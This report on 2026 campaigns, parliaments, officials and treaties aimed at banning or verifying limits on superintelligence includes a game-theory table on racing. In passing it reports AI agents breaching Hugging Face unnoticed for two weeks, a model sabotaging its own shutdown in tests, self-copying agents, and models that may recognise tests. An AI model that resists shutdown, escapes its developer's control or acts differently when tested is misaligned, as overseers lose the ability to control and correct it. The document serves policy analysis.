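In late July, Fortune reported on London politicians who wanted AI formally recognised as a national and global security threat. They were ControlAI's supporters at Westminster and in the devolved legislatures, with Baroness Berger as their leading voice. The demand had no legal effect, neither House had voted on it, and no London authority had acted. Recognition by ministers would not by itself oblige developers to do anything, though it might make it easier to find money and parliamentary time for a law that did.

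Berger told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition, guardrails, and serious investment in British AI. She complained that the UK was "completely reliant" on American and Chinese models. Like Mieves, she wanted her country to have more AI of its own and the world not to build the most dangerous kind.

### Why ask for a treaty?

A national ban in Canada or Germany would have the same weakness as Sobel's, because most frontier training happens elsewhere. A witness told the Canadian House ethics committee in January 2026 that no country could manage the race alone and that domestic action would not be enough to protect Canadians. The witness wanted Canada to prepare a treaty that the United States and China might sign "when the crisis hits", according to the House of Commons of Canada. Meanwhile, Canada could ban deepfakes, support displaced workers and protect critical infrastructure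 from cyberattacks.

Whether the great powers would sign a treaty banning superintelligence depends on whether they think they could control it. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If every government believed that nobody could control such a system, none would gain by building it first, and each would mainly need assurance that the others had stopped too. But a government that expects to control it has a reason to cheat, because the first to build it could dominate everyone else. Verification would then have to catch cheating early, and the penalties would have to outweigh the gains from cheating. Trump's remarks at the UN put him among those who expect to control it.

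The July escapes were an early test of whether a crisis would change minds. They helped persuade 20 governments to ask for an international institution, but they did not persuade the US government. A worse incident might persuade it, if people still had enough control afterward to sign an agreement.

### What a middle power's parliament can do

Middle powers such as Canada have some influence abroad but cannot dictate terms to the United States or China. Their parliaments have most control over what happens on their own territory. Telus, a Canadian telecoms company, is going ahead with two AI data centres in Vancouver and expanding another in Kamloops, and people marched against the new centres in June (Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *‘State of emergency’*). Canada's Parliament could require operators to report very large training runs, or forbid runs above a compute cap. The provinces, which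 control most electricity and land use, could refuse to connect new sites. Such rules would stop a developer from using Canada to escape limits elsewhere, but on their own they would mostly move the work to another country.

Politicians who want limits on frontier AI often also want more computing power at home. A motion for the German Greens' party conference in November called for more data centres in Europe. An amendment, *Änderungsantrag zu KI-03* (Marxen, 2026), would have removed that passage and given drinking water and household energy priority over data centres. Its new wording concerned resources and local planning, not the danger of superintelligence. Shortly after publication, the amendment had 53 of the 91 co-sponsors it needed.

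A country can also regulate foreign developers by refusing to let them sell a model there until they have had it tested. The EU's AI Act already lets officials restrict access to a market of about 450 million people. Canada has roughly 41 million, so a company might delay its release there and accept the lost sales. The United States could also retaliate. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies the day before the first payments were due, after Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

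Parliaments have less control over negotiations. In Canada, the cabinet negotiates and ratifies treaties, and Parliament only has to approve the domestic laws needed to carry them out. The Bundestag has more power because major treaties need its consent. Both parliaments can question ministers, pass motions and fund the technical work that verification would require.

Canada has led a treaty campaign before, hosting the signing of the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines, which most countries joined without the United States, Russia or China. That treaty still did some good, because each country that gave up mines reduced the number in the ground. A ban on superintelligence without the United States and China would do much less, because the companies most likely to build it could continue. A middle-power treaty would have to serve as a draft for the great powers to join later,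 or as a way for many countries to close their markets together.

### Does this support cost anything?

A sceptic can say that Canadian and German legislators are proposing restrictions on other countries' companies. The Canadian statement would not shut down any laboratory in Canada, and its supporters can tell voters they acted while having no lost jobs or higher budget to defend.

That is a fair reason not to treat the signatures as a sign of what these legislators would give up, but they could still be right about the danger. People may judge a risk they face more fairly when they don't profit from it. Limits would also have some economic cost in their own countries. Canada has a developer of large language models, Cohere, whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, shared the Montreal stage with Solomon. The Canadian Press reports that Gomez accused the big American companies of trying to "pull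 up the ladder" by setting the rules themselves, and called estimates of a 10 percent chance of extinction a "gut vibe check". He is right that nobody has measured such a probability, though governments often have to prepare for dangers they can't measure. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, likewise said that calls for a slowdown served American companies. He had a domestic developer, Mistral, to think about.

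A vote on a measure that burdens domestic businesses would be a better test of these legislators' commitment. A Canadian bill to cap training runs in the country's data centres would affect Cohere if the company grew, and a rule delaying untested foreign models would inconvenience businesses that use them.

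## Why do some retired military and security officials oppose the race to superintelligence?

Retired officials who oppose the race argue that a country gains nothing by being first to build a machine it cannot control, and that a rival might attack to stop it from trying. The most senior of them, Admiral Mike Mullen, chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Other former officials think falling behind China is the greater danger. The two groups differ mainly on how likely a government is to lose control of superintelligence, and on whether inspectors could verify compliance with a treaty against building it.

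### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, released the Statement on 22 October 2025. In about 30 words, it calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only if scientists broadly agree that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the project. It doesn't name anyone to judge whether these conditions are met.

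The second condition was far from met at the time. In a poll that the institute released with the Statement, 30 percent of American adults thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 percent wanted confirmation first that people could control it and make it safe, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

The preamble lists national security risks, lost freedoms and human extinction among the dangers (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). Besides Mullen, the signatories with a security background include Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser; Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director at the National Security Council; Mark Beall, a former director of AI policy at the Pentagon; and Des Browne, a former British defence secretary.

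*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes two of these officials. Wolfsthal said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "must not be unleashed" until developers and their funders know that it cannot escape human control. Most developers expect to reach AGI before superintelligence, so his condition would apply earlier than the Statement's. Beall called superintelligence without proper safeguards "power without moral restraint".

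The announcement has no comment from Mullen or Rice, so it doesn't explain why they signed. The Statement also leaves open whether the United States should stop if China continues, which is probably the most important question for a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs like Mullen. A signatory could favour a ban like Sanders and Casar's, which would apply whatever other countries did, or accept only a treaty.

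Some serving officials share part of the concern. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential to cause harm, though he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", according to the House of Lords Library. He wanted the security services to think about how to defend the country against AI systems that evade human control, but he did not call for a ban.

### Why being first might not help

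The security case against racing has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, so the state that builds one first gains no advantage from it.
2. Rivals who fear that the leader will dominate or destroy them may sabotage or attack it before it finishes.
3. Each state is therefore safer if they all stop, provided that each can check on the others.

Browne, who was defence secretary from 2006 to 2008 and later worked on nuclear disarmament, argued for the first premise at length in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, which RUSI published in 2026 as he retired from the House of Lords. He recalls that before the first nuclear test, in 1945, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the chance was extremely small and went ahead. He argues that nobody has a similar calculation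 for superintelligence, and that leading scientists say they have no means of controlling it.

Browne adds that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. Deterrence depends on leaders deciding when to use their weapons, so a weapon that decided for itself would be useless to them. He concludes that no state has an interest in building such a system, and wants Britain to ban it at home and then form a coalition of countries to prohibit it everywhere.

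The comparison with 1945 proves less than Browne suggests. The lack of a reassuring calculation shows that the risk is unknown, not that it is high. His argument is stronger as a case for waiting, because a government that guesses wrong about extinction can't try again.

A rival has reason to intervene whether it expects the leader in the race to keep control of superintelligence, and fears domination, or to lose control, and fears catastrophe. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect sabotage, from cyberattacks on its training runs to physical attacks on its data centres. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had chaired the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

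Some American analysts already discuss using extreme measures to stop China from reaching AGI. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official at the Center for a New American Security, said the United States should prepare for scenarios in which it has to use them, including military strikes on Chinese data centres. Chinese planners could reason the same way about data centres in Texas.

### Race or hold

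The conclusion depends on how likely a state is to lose control. Suppose two countries each choose to race or to hold back. Winning the race and keeping control is worth +10, and losing the race to a rival that keeps control is worth −10. If either country loses control, both get −100. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows one country's average result when the chance of losing control is 5 percent and 20 percent. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

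| | The other country holds | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds | 0 at either level of risk | −14.5 at 5%; −28 at 20% |
| This country races | +4.5 at 5%; −12 at 20% | −5 at 5%; −20 at 20% |

If the chance of losing control is 5 percent, racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. Both countries therefore race and end up at −5, although both would have had 0 if they had held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, racing alone leaves a country at −12, so it should hold as long as the other does. The threshold is a risk of 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, where 10 × (1 − p) equals 100 × p and p is the chance of losing control. If a catastrophe counts as −1,000, which seems fairer for extinction, the threshold falls to about 1 percent.

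Even at 20 percent, a country does better by racing if it is sure the other will, because holding back would not protect it from the other's mistakes. That would change if a second racer made the catastrophe much more likely, for instance because both countries hurried.

Verification matters at every level of risk, but how good it has to be varies. At a 20 percent risk, a country should hold back unless it thinks the other is more than 60 percent likely to be racing in secret. At 10 percent, a suspicion of just over 10 percent makes racing the better choice. At 5 percent, cheating is tempting even against an honest partner, so inspections have to deter it. If getting caught ends a project and brings penalties worth −5, inspectors would need to catch nearly half of all attempts.

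A government acts on the risk it believes it faces, so one that is confident of keeping control of its AI has a reason to cheat on a treaty. The threat of sabotage could deter it without a treaty, but attacks on data centres could also start the war that the treaty was meant to prevent.

### Mark Beall's two races

Beall agrees with much of what supporters of the race want. In his written testimony for the June 2025 House hearing, he said the United States was in two races with China (Beall, 2025). The first is for commercial, military and political advantage, and he wanted America to "dominate" it through deregulation and faster deployment. The second is towards superintelligence, which he said "cannot be won – only survived". He favoured a narrow dialogue with Beijing on superintelligence and thought "maybe there could be a deal" if the two sides could verify it.

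In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a speech to AI researchers, Beall calls for a "grand bargain" with China because neither country knows how to build advanced AI that it can reliably steer. He fears that the prospect of a permanent advantage will tempt states into pre-emptive war, and mentions the assassination of scientists, cyber weapons that corrupt training runs and a war over Taiwan's chip factories. He calls talk of bombing data centres irresponsible, but wants American and British forces to prepare for such attacks. He also wants tighter export controls, classified testing of frontier models and plans for nationalization as a last resort.

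This position is harder to dismiss as naive about China than a simple call to stop. Its weak point is that the race to sell AI is hard to separate from the race to build superintelligence, because both use the same chips, engineers and models. Deregulation and rapid data centre construction would help American companies sell AI, but would also help them build superintelligence sooner. Kokotajlo's proposed cap on computing power for AI research is one way to separate the races, because it would limit research without limiting sales. Beall's testimony doesn't propose such a limit.

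### The case for staying ahead

Former officials on the other side of this debate point to how small the American lead is. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He attributed most of the lead to chips. He said China makes only about 4 percent as many as Nvidia, but smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. Ylli Bajraktari, who was chief of staff to Donald Trump's national security adviser H. R. McMaster and now runs a think tank on technological competition, called the race increasingly "neck and neck". He said China was repeating what it had done with 5G, drones and solar panels, which was to take a technology, produce it at scale at home and sell it cheaply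 abroad.

Chris Brose, a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, argues that a lost lead in AI could be permanent. During the Cold War, a country with fewer missiles could build more. But if AI helps to design better AI, the leader improves faster, and the country behind may never catch up. Thiessen (2026) uses this argument in *The AI danger that matters most?* to oppose a nuclear-style freeze, which he thinks would give Beijing the advantage. Brose is now president of Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome.

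Thomas Mahnken, a former Pentagon official who testified alongside Beall, said the main mistakes Congress could make were weak export controls and overregulation. He also said that China was having no comparable debate about safety (thezvi). Robert Dees, a retired major general, takes the arms race as given. His main argument in *A retired general's warning* (Dees, 2026) is that America cannot fight that race with technology it doesn't control. He means control by the United States, whereas Browne means control by any human.

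Dodge and Hochberg (2026), two scholars who are not retired officials, make the most detailed case against a treaty in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. China is behind in models and hardware, so a treaty that slowed everyone else would help it even without very successful cheating. They compare the violations they expect from China with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's record on nuclear arms control.

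Dodge and Hochberg also doubt that inspections could work. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. Existing controls already have gaps. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States and its allies to develop AI as fast as possible while denying China chips, machine tools and talent, which could preserve the allies' advantage for five to ten years.

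### How the two sides answer each other

The objection that a ban would disarm only those who obey it applies most strongly to a ban by one country or a treaty that nobody can verify. Beall would accept neither, because he makes any deal conditional on verification. His disagreement with Dodge and Hochberg is therefore about whether verification is possible.

Their example of the legal brief and the phishing campaign shows that inspectors could not tell what people were using a model for, but inspectors enforcing a limit on training would not need to. They would have to find large concentrations of chips drawing tens of megawatts for months. The smuggling cases are better evidence that such a limit would be hard to verify, because a government that loses track of its own exports would struggle to count another country's chips. But the export controls that Dodge and Hochberg recommend require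 much of the same tracking, though the United States can impose them without China's cooperation.

The Soviet record on arms treaties supports both sides of the debate over an AI treaty. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining a treaty that banned such weapons but had no inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which did have inspections, it destroyed more than 1,800 missiles. Russia broke that treaty long after the inspections had ended. This history is a good reason to reject an unverified AI treaty, but not to rule out every treaty.

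Brose's argument about permanent leads also helps his opponents. In the table, doubling both the value of winning and the cost of losing raises the risk at which a country should stop racing from about 9 percent to 17 percent. But Beall and others expect the same self-improvement that would make a lead permanent to take AI beyond human control. If it raises the risk of losing control by more than it raises the stakes, Brose's argument becomes a reason to stop. Dodge and Hochberg's argument has a similar problem. They describe AI as developing "a mind of their own" and cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow it, but they never explain how going faster would help the United States keep control of such systems.

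Supporters of a slowdown have also questioned whether it would cost America its lead. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, Vagle (2026) argues that people who expect China to win misjudge what China can do. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that turned out not to exist. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's real advantage is that it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If the United States capped research spending and China's models became as good as America's, America could still run about nine times as many copies.

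That reply depends heavily on the ratio. If Sullivan's 40 percent means China can use 40 percent as much computing power as the United States, the U.S. advantage is only two and a half to one. The two figures may measure different things, such as yearly chip supply and total stock, but anyone proposing a slowdown on these grounds would need to reconcile them. Closing the loopholes Sullivan described would also strengthen Parrack's case, because tighter export controls could make a slowdown less risky for the United States.

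A treaty would also have to appeal to China. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing won't sign one that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington would need to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. This is a problem for anyone who, like Beall, wants both a treaty and a lasting American lead.

Sullivan is between the two camps. He values the lead and doesn't think China is ready for an agreement on pacing AI development, but he expects the two countries to need one eventually. He said the most important race might be "avoiding a race to the bottom", in which neither side takes safety measures because each is trying to beat the other. He also rejected Senator Ted Cruz's view that American killer robots would be preferable to Chinese ones.

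### What a retired official's name adds

Mullen chaired the Joint Chiefs, which made him the president's main military adviser, so opponents can't easily claim that he doesn't understand deterrence or China. His experience is most relevant to how rivals would react to an American lead and whether a military could trust inspections. It is much less relevant to whether a superintelligent machine would escape control. Browne openly relies on AI scientists for that question, and officials who want to race have no better source. An admiral's signature therefore adds very little support for the first premise, though it does strengthen the second.

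Retired officials also cannot vote on the laws they ask for, although Browne could while he sat in the House of Lords. In January 2026 he asked the government whether existing regulation was adequate and suggested that a lack of rules can hold innovation back (Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate*, 2026). The minister replied that regulators needed the capacity and expertise to keep up. By the time Browne's article calling for a British ban appeared, he was leaving the House and would not be able to vote for one.

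Many signatories do little more in public after signing, but some stay active. In March 2026 Rice signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, another Future of Life Institute appeal, and Mullen reportedly did too. The declaration calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is a consensus on safety, compulsory shutdown mechanisms for advanced AI, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause harm, according to AI Productivity's *Pro-Human AI Declaration Unites Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Against AI Monopolies*. These demands are more specific than the Statement's but still far from a draft law. Beall works on the subject full time as president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

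In June 2026 former officials in both camps tried to influence the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. More than 20 security experts, former officials and heads of advocacy groups asked for five provisions on AI export controls, warning that America's lead was real but fragile (FDD Action's *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026)). Beall and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, signed a separate letter asking for safeguards on autonomous weapons (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Ahead of NDAA Markup, NatSec and AI Leaders Call for Human Oversight*). Such requests are more likely to become law than a ban on superintelligence, but they would not stop anyone from building it.

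## What have former heads of state and diplomats asked governments to agree?

Former heads of state and diplomats have mainly asked governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026 that bans a short list of AI behaviors and uses. Governments will miss that deadline. Some have signed declarations on testing and reporting, but these are not binding, and the United States opposes any new global body to control AI.

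### The text and the people who signed it

Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines on 22 September 2025, at the UN's 80th anniversary meeting. Its organisers were CeSIA, a French AI safety centre; The Future Society, a non-profit that advises governments; and a research centre at Berkeley.

The four-paragraph text warns that AI could soon far surpass human abilities, making engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and large-scale manipulation more likely, and that AI will become harder to control. It urges governments to reach an agreement that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026.

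The call's text doesn't name any specific red lines. The campaign's website, CeSIA and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), gives examples but doesn't endorse any of them, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. That made the call easier to sign, because people worried about autonomous weapons or rogue agents could support the same text. It also meant that governments were given a deadline for reaching an agreement but no draft to work from.

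More than 200 people, including nine former heads of state or ministers, signed the call at its launch, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The best known of the nine were former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, and former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta. More than 300 people have now signed, 11 of them former leaders or ministers. Some are sitting legislators, such as Lord Clement-Jones and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote California's transparency law. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai also signed.

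Two of the diplomats who signed have directly relevant experience. Ahmet Üzümcü ran the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check that countries have given up their chemical weapons. Csaba Kőrösi presided over the UN General Assembly, which would probably have to vote on any UN treaty process. Their comments to the campaign were general appeals to act, and neither explained how an AI inspectorate would work.

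### Forbidden uses and forbidden behaviours

A ban on a use of AI restricts people. One of the campaign's examples is a ban on giving an AI system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A government that did this would break the ban however capable the system was.

Forbidding a behaviour restricts what a system can do. The campaign's examples include AI that can copy itself or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. A developer would break this rule by building such a system, even if nobody misused it.

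Rules on use would mainly restrict armies, police forces and other customers and would not affect most frontier developers, whereas rules on behaviour would restrict the developers, often before release. Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, neither kind would prohibit a level of intelligence. A ban on self-improvement would come close if it had no exception for authorised work. That exception is large, because a company could authorise the research itself.

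Some examples are hard to classify. The campaign lists AI that helps to develop weapons of mass destruction under behaviours, but the same model may help a chemist make a pesticide and a terrorist make a nerve agent. A limit on the model's abilities would have to specify how much help the model may give.

The examples might also not have covered the best-known incident of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The campaign's cyber example would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, but one of the models involved was unreleased, and a repository of AI software may not qualify as critical infrastructure. Another example would forbid systems that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of them. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents at once, but it took nearly two weeks to notice what they were doing.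 Diplomats would have to decide whether the ability to shut a system down is enough if nobody knows that it needs to be shut down.

### What makes a red line verifiable

The call asks for "clear and verifiable" red lines. To set one for self-replication, negotiators would first have to define it, for example as a model copying its weights to a computer its developer doesn't control and running there. They would also need a standard test, with the same tools and time for every model, and a pass mark. Inspectors would need access to the models companies use internally as well as those they sell. The campaign suggests that an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could write the audit rules and check compliance, while national governments license developers and punish violations.

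Even a good test can only set an upper limit on the risk. Suppose a model fails to copy itself in all 300 trials. If its chance of success in each trial is p, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300, which drops below 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. Inspectors could then be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than 1 percent.

A ceiling of 1 percent may not be low enough. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the test that led to the July breach, and at a rate of 1 percent about 100 of them would copy themselves. Inspectors would need about 30,000 trials without a single success to lower the ceiling to 1 in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere, which is doubtful if it can recognise tests.

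Forbidden uses are often easier to define but harder to inspect. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The rule is clear, but neither country would let foreigners check its launch systems. The rule may hold anyway, because few leaders would want to hand that decision to AI. Mass surveillance is a harder case. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a nonbinding recommendation against using AI for it. China, one of those members, still monitors its citizens on a vast scale.

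### What The Elders asked for

The Elders are a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007, and both Robinson and Santos have chaired it. In 2023, soon after the heads of several AI companies had compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, the Elders made a more precise request than the Red Lines campaign did. They wanted a country or group of countries to ask the UN General Assembly to have the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, draft a treaty creating an international AI safety agency modeled on the IAEA.

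This proposal specified who should act and by what procedure, but not what the agency could forbid. It would also have been slow. The commission finished a draft statute for an international criminal court in 1994, but governments didn't agree on a treaty until 1998, and it came into force in 2002.

A later appeal, The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, asks for less internationally. Five Elders signed it with 11 others, mostly scientists and technology experts. They want governments to regulate AI companies so that profit does not come before public safety, and they reject the argument that competition between countries makes this impossible. The only international step they ask for is "a more inclusive global dialogue", with an essential role for the UN. The appeal does not mention a treaty, an agency or red lines.

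Robinson and Santos signed both this appeal and the Red Lines call, so the appeal's milder wording probably doesn't mean they gave up on a treaty. The appeal also covers surveillance, discrimination and data centres' water use. Its signatories may have found it easier to agree on national regulation than on which of these problems a treaty should cover.

### Chemical weapons

The Red Lines campaign answers the charge that it is unrealistic by listing treaties that rival governments have signed. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is probably its best example. Members may not develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. They must declare their stocks and relevant factories, and OPCW inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed and visit chemical plants. Members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

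Many dangerous chemicals, like AI, also have peaceful uses, and the Chemical Weapons Convention handles this well. It bans toxic chemicals intended for weapons, and adds limits and reporting duties for the riskiest ones. An AI treaty could likewise require developers to report very large training runs and leave most other AI unregulated.

But inspectors can verify only what they can find. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, while Üzümcü headed the OPCW, and handed over the stocks it had declared. International investigators found that its government used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017. Limits on AI would be even harder to verify. Burning a tank of sarin destroys it, but an inspector who watches a company delete a model's weights can't know whether somebody kept a copy on a portable drive.

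Giving up chemical weapons was also fairly easy for the strongest armies, which had other ways to win wars, but governments and companies expect enormous gains from frontier AI. This is a good argument for starting with narrow red lines, because a developer can stop a model from helping with nerve agents and still sell it.

### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 forbids its members to acquire nuclear weapons, except for the five countries that already had them. Those five promised to pursue disarmament, and the others kept the right to civil nuclear power. The IAEA checks the countries without weapons by tracking their uranium and plutonium with measurements, seals, cameras and visits. It aims to detect within about a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing.

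Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI, since they are hard to make and a frontier model needs thousands of them. Speed would matter for AI inspectors too, because 30,000 Nvidia H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 79 days. An inspector who came every three months could miss an entire training run. Inspectors would need continuous monitoring or records that the operator couldn't alter.

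The comparison with nuclear weapons becomes less accurate over time because physics fixes how much plutonium a bomb needs, while better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given AI ability. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to look for smaller and smaller training runs.

The nuclear analogy also fails politically. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the leading powers keep their nuclear weapons and restrained almost everyone else. Red lines would have to restrain the United States and China first, because they have the most capable AI developers. Treaties between Washington and Moscow did restrain the leading nuclear powers, but only when both governments wanted them to.

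### Human cloning

The campaign says the UN Declaration on Human Cloning established a crucial global norm, but governments adopted it only after failing to agree on a treaty. France and Germany had proposed a treaty in 2001 to ban reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby that is a genetic copy of another person. Almost every government agreed with that aim, but the United States and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research, which Britain and others allowed. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted the non-binding declaration instead, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions.

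The declaration has no inspectors. Nobody has credibly shown that they have cloned a baby, but there are good explanations besides the declaration. Many countries ban human cloning in national law, the technique would be very dangerous for mother and child, and it offers little profit. None of these reasons applies to AI agents that can improve themselves, which would be worth a great deal to their developer.

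The cloning negotiations are more useful as a warning, because governments lost a ban that nearly all of them wanted by trying to add one they disagreed about. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a way to avoid this at the UN Security Council in September 2026. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to assess models and check compliance, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

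### What governments did in 2026

Under the Red Lines campaign's own timetable, governments could endorse the first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and a new UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, could define more in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, a General Assembly resolution could invite negotiations or a group of ministers could launch them. This plan was more realistic than the call, but even if everything had gone well, the year would have ended with the start of negotiations rather than the enforceable agreement the signatories wanted.

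In September, leaders and foreign ministers from 20 countries, including Canada's Mark Carney, and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement. The Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces it. They suggested an international institution and called for compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation. The institution could call a meeting if AI crossed certain thresholds, whereas a red line would forbid anyone to cross them.

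The Security Council met on 23 September for its first session specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In the General Assembly's annual debate, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five speakers four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global safety standards.

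The US government rejected these proposals. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause it or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). In June Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, had already said that governments should see AI mainly as an opportunity, not as something to restrict (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). The Red Lines website lists Vice President JD Vance among the politicians who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with what his government told the council.

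China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China can easily hold this position while the United States refuses such oversight, because nobody can test how much inspection Beijing would accept. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two countries agreed that week to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November. The channel could help in an emergency, but it does not prohibit anything.

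### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron brought governments and companies together on 9 November to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The call, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a shared repository of findings, faster warnings about serious incidents and confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers commit to having ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. This commitment goes further than the American Kill Switch Act, which covers only systems a company offers to others.

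The Paris Call isn't binding, and a company that breaks its promises faces no penalty. Developers would support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives them considerable discretion. The signatories set no common limits on risk. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, which helped organise the Red Lines call, said the declaration lacked teeth.

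OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Stanciuc counted six governments and ten companies, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and adding the Japanese company Sakana AI. On either count, most of the 20 countries behind the September statement did not sign.

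### Guterres's one-year framework

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Member states could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

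The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also repeated his call for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. For frontier models he asked for a "framework", which could mean a treaty or voluntary guidelines. He may have chosen the word to keep more governments in the discussion. His term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

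| Appeal | What it asks for or promises | Would it bind anyone? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Elders, 2023 | A treaty creating an AI safety agency | Yes, the states that join | None |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 | Enforceable prohibitions | Yes | End of 2026 |
| The Elders' later appeal | National regulation and a global dialogue | Only through national laws | None |
| Leaders' statement, September 2026 | Compulsory testing; exploring an institution | Only if governments pass laws | None |
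| Paris Call, November 2026 | Evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, incident warnings | No | None |
| Guterres, November 2026 | A framework with independent oversight | Not specified | November 2027 |

### Can governments still meet the deadline?

Governments can't meet the end-of-2026 deadline in a way the signatories would recognise. Less than four weeks remain, and governments would have to choose the red lines, define them, create an inspectorate and agree on penalties. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines was unusually quick, and it still took 14 months from Canada's invitation to the signing ceremony.

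The campaign's smaller goal, a joint statement by ministers to open negotiations, is still possible but unlikely, because neither the September statement nor the Paris Call mentions negotiating a treaty.

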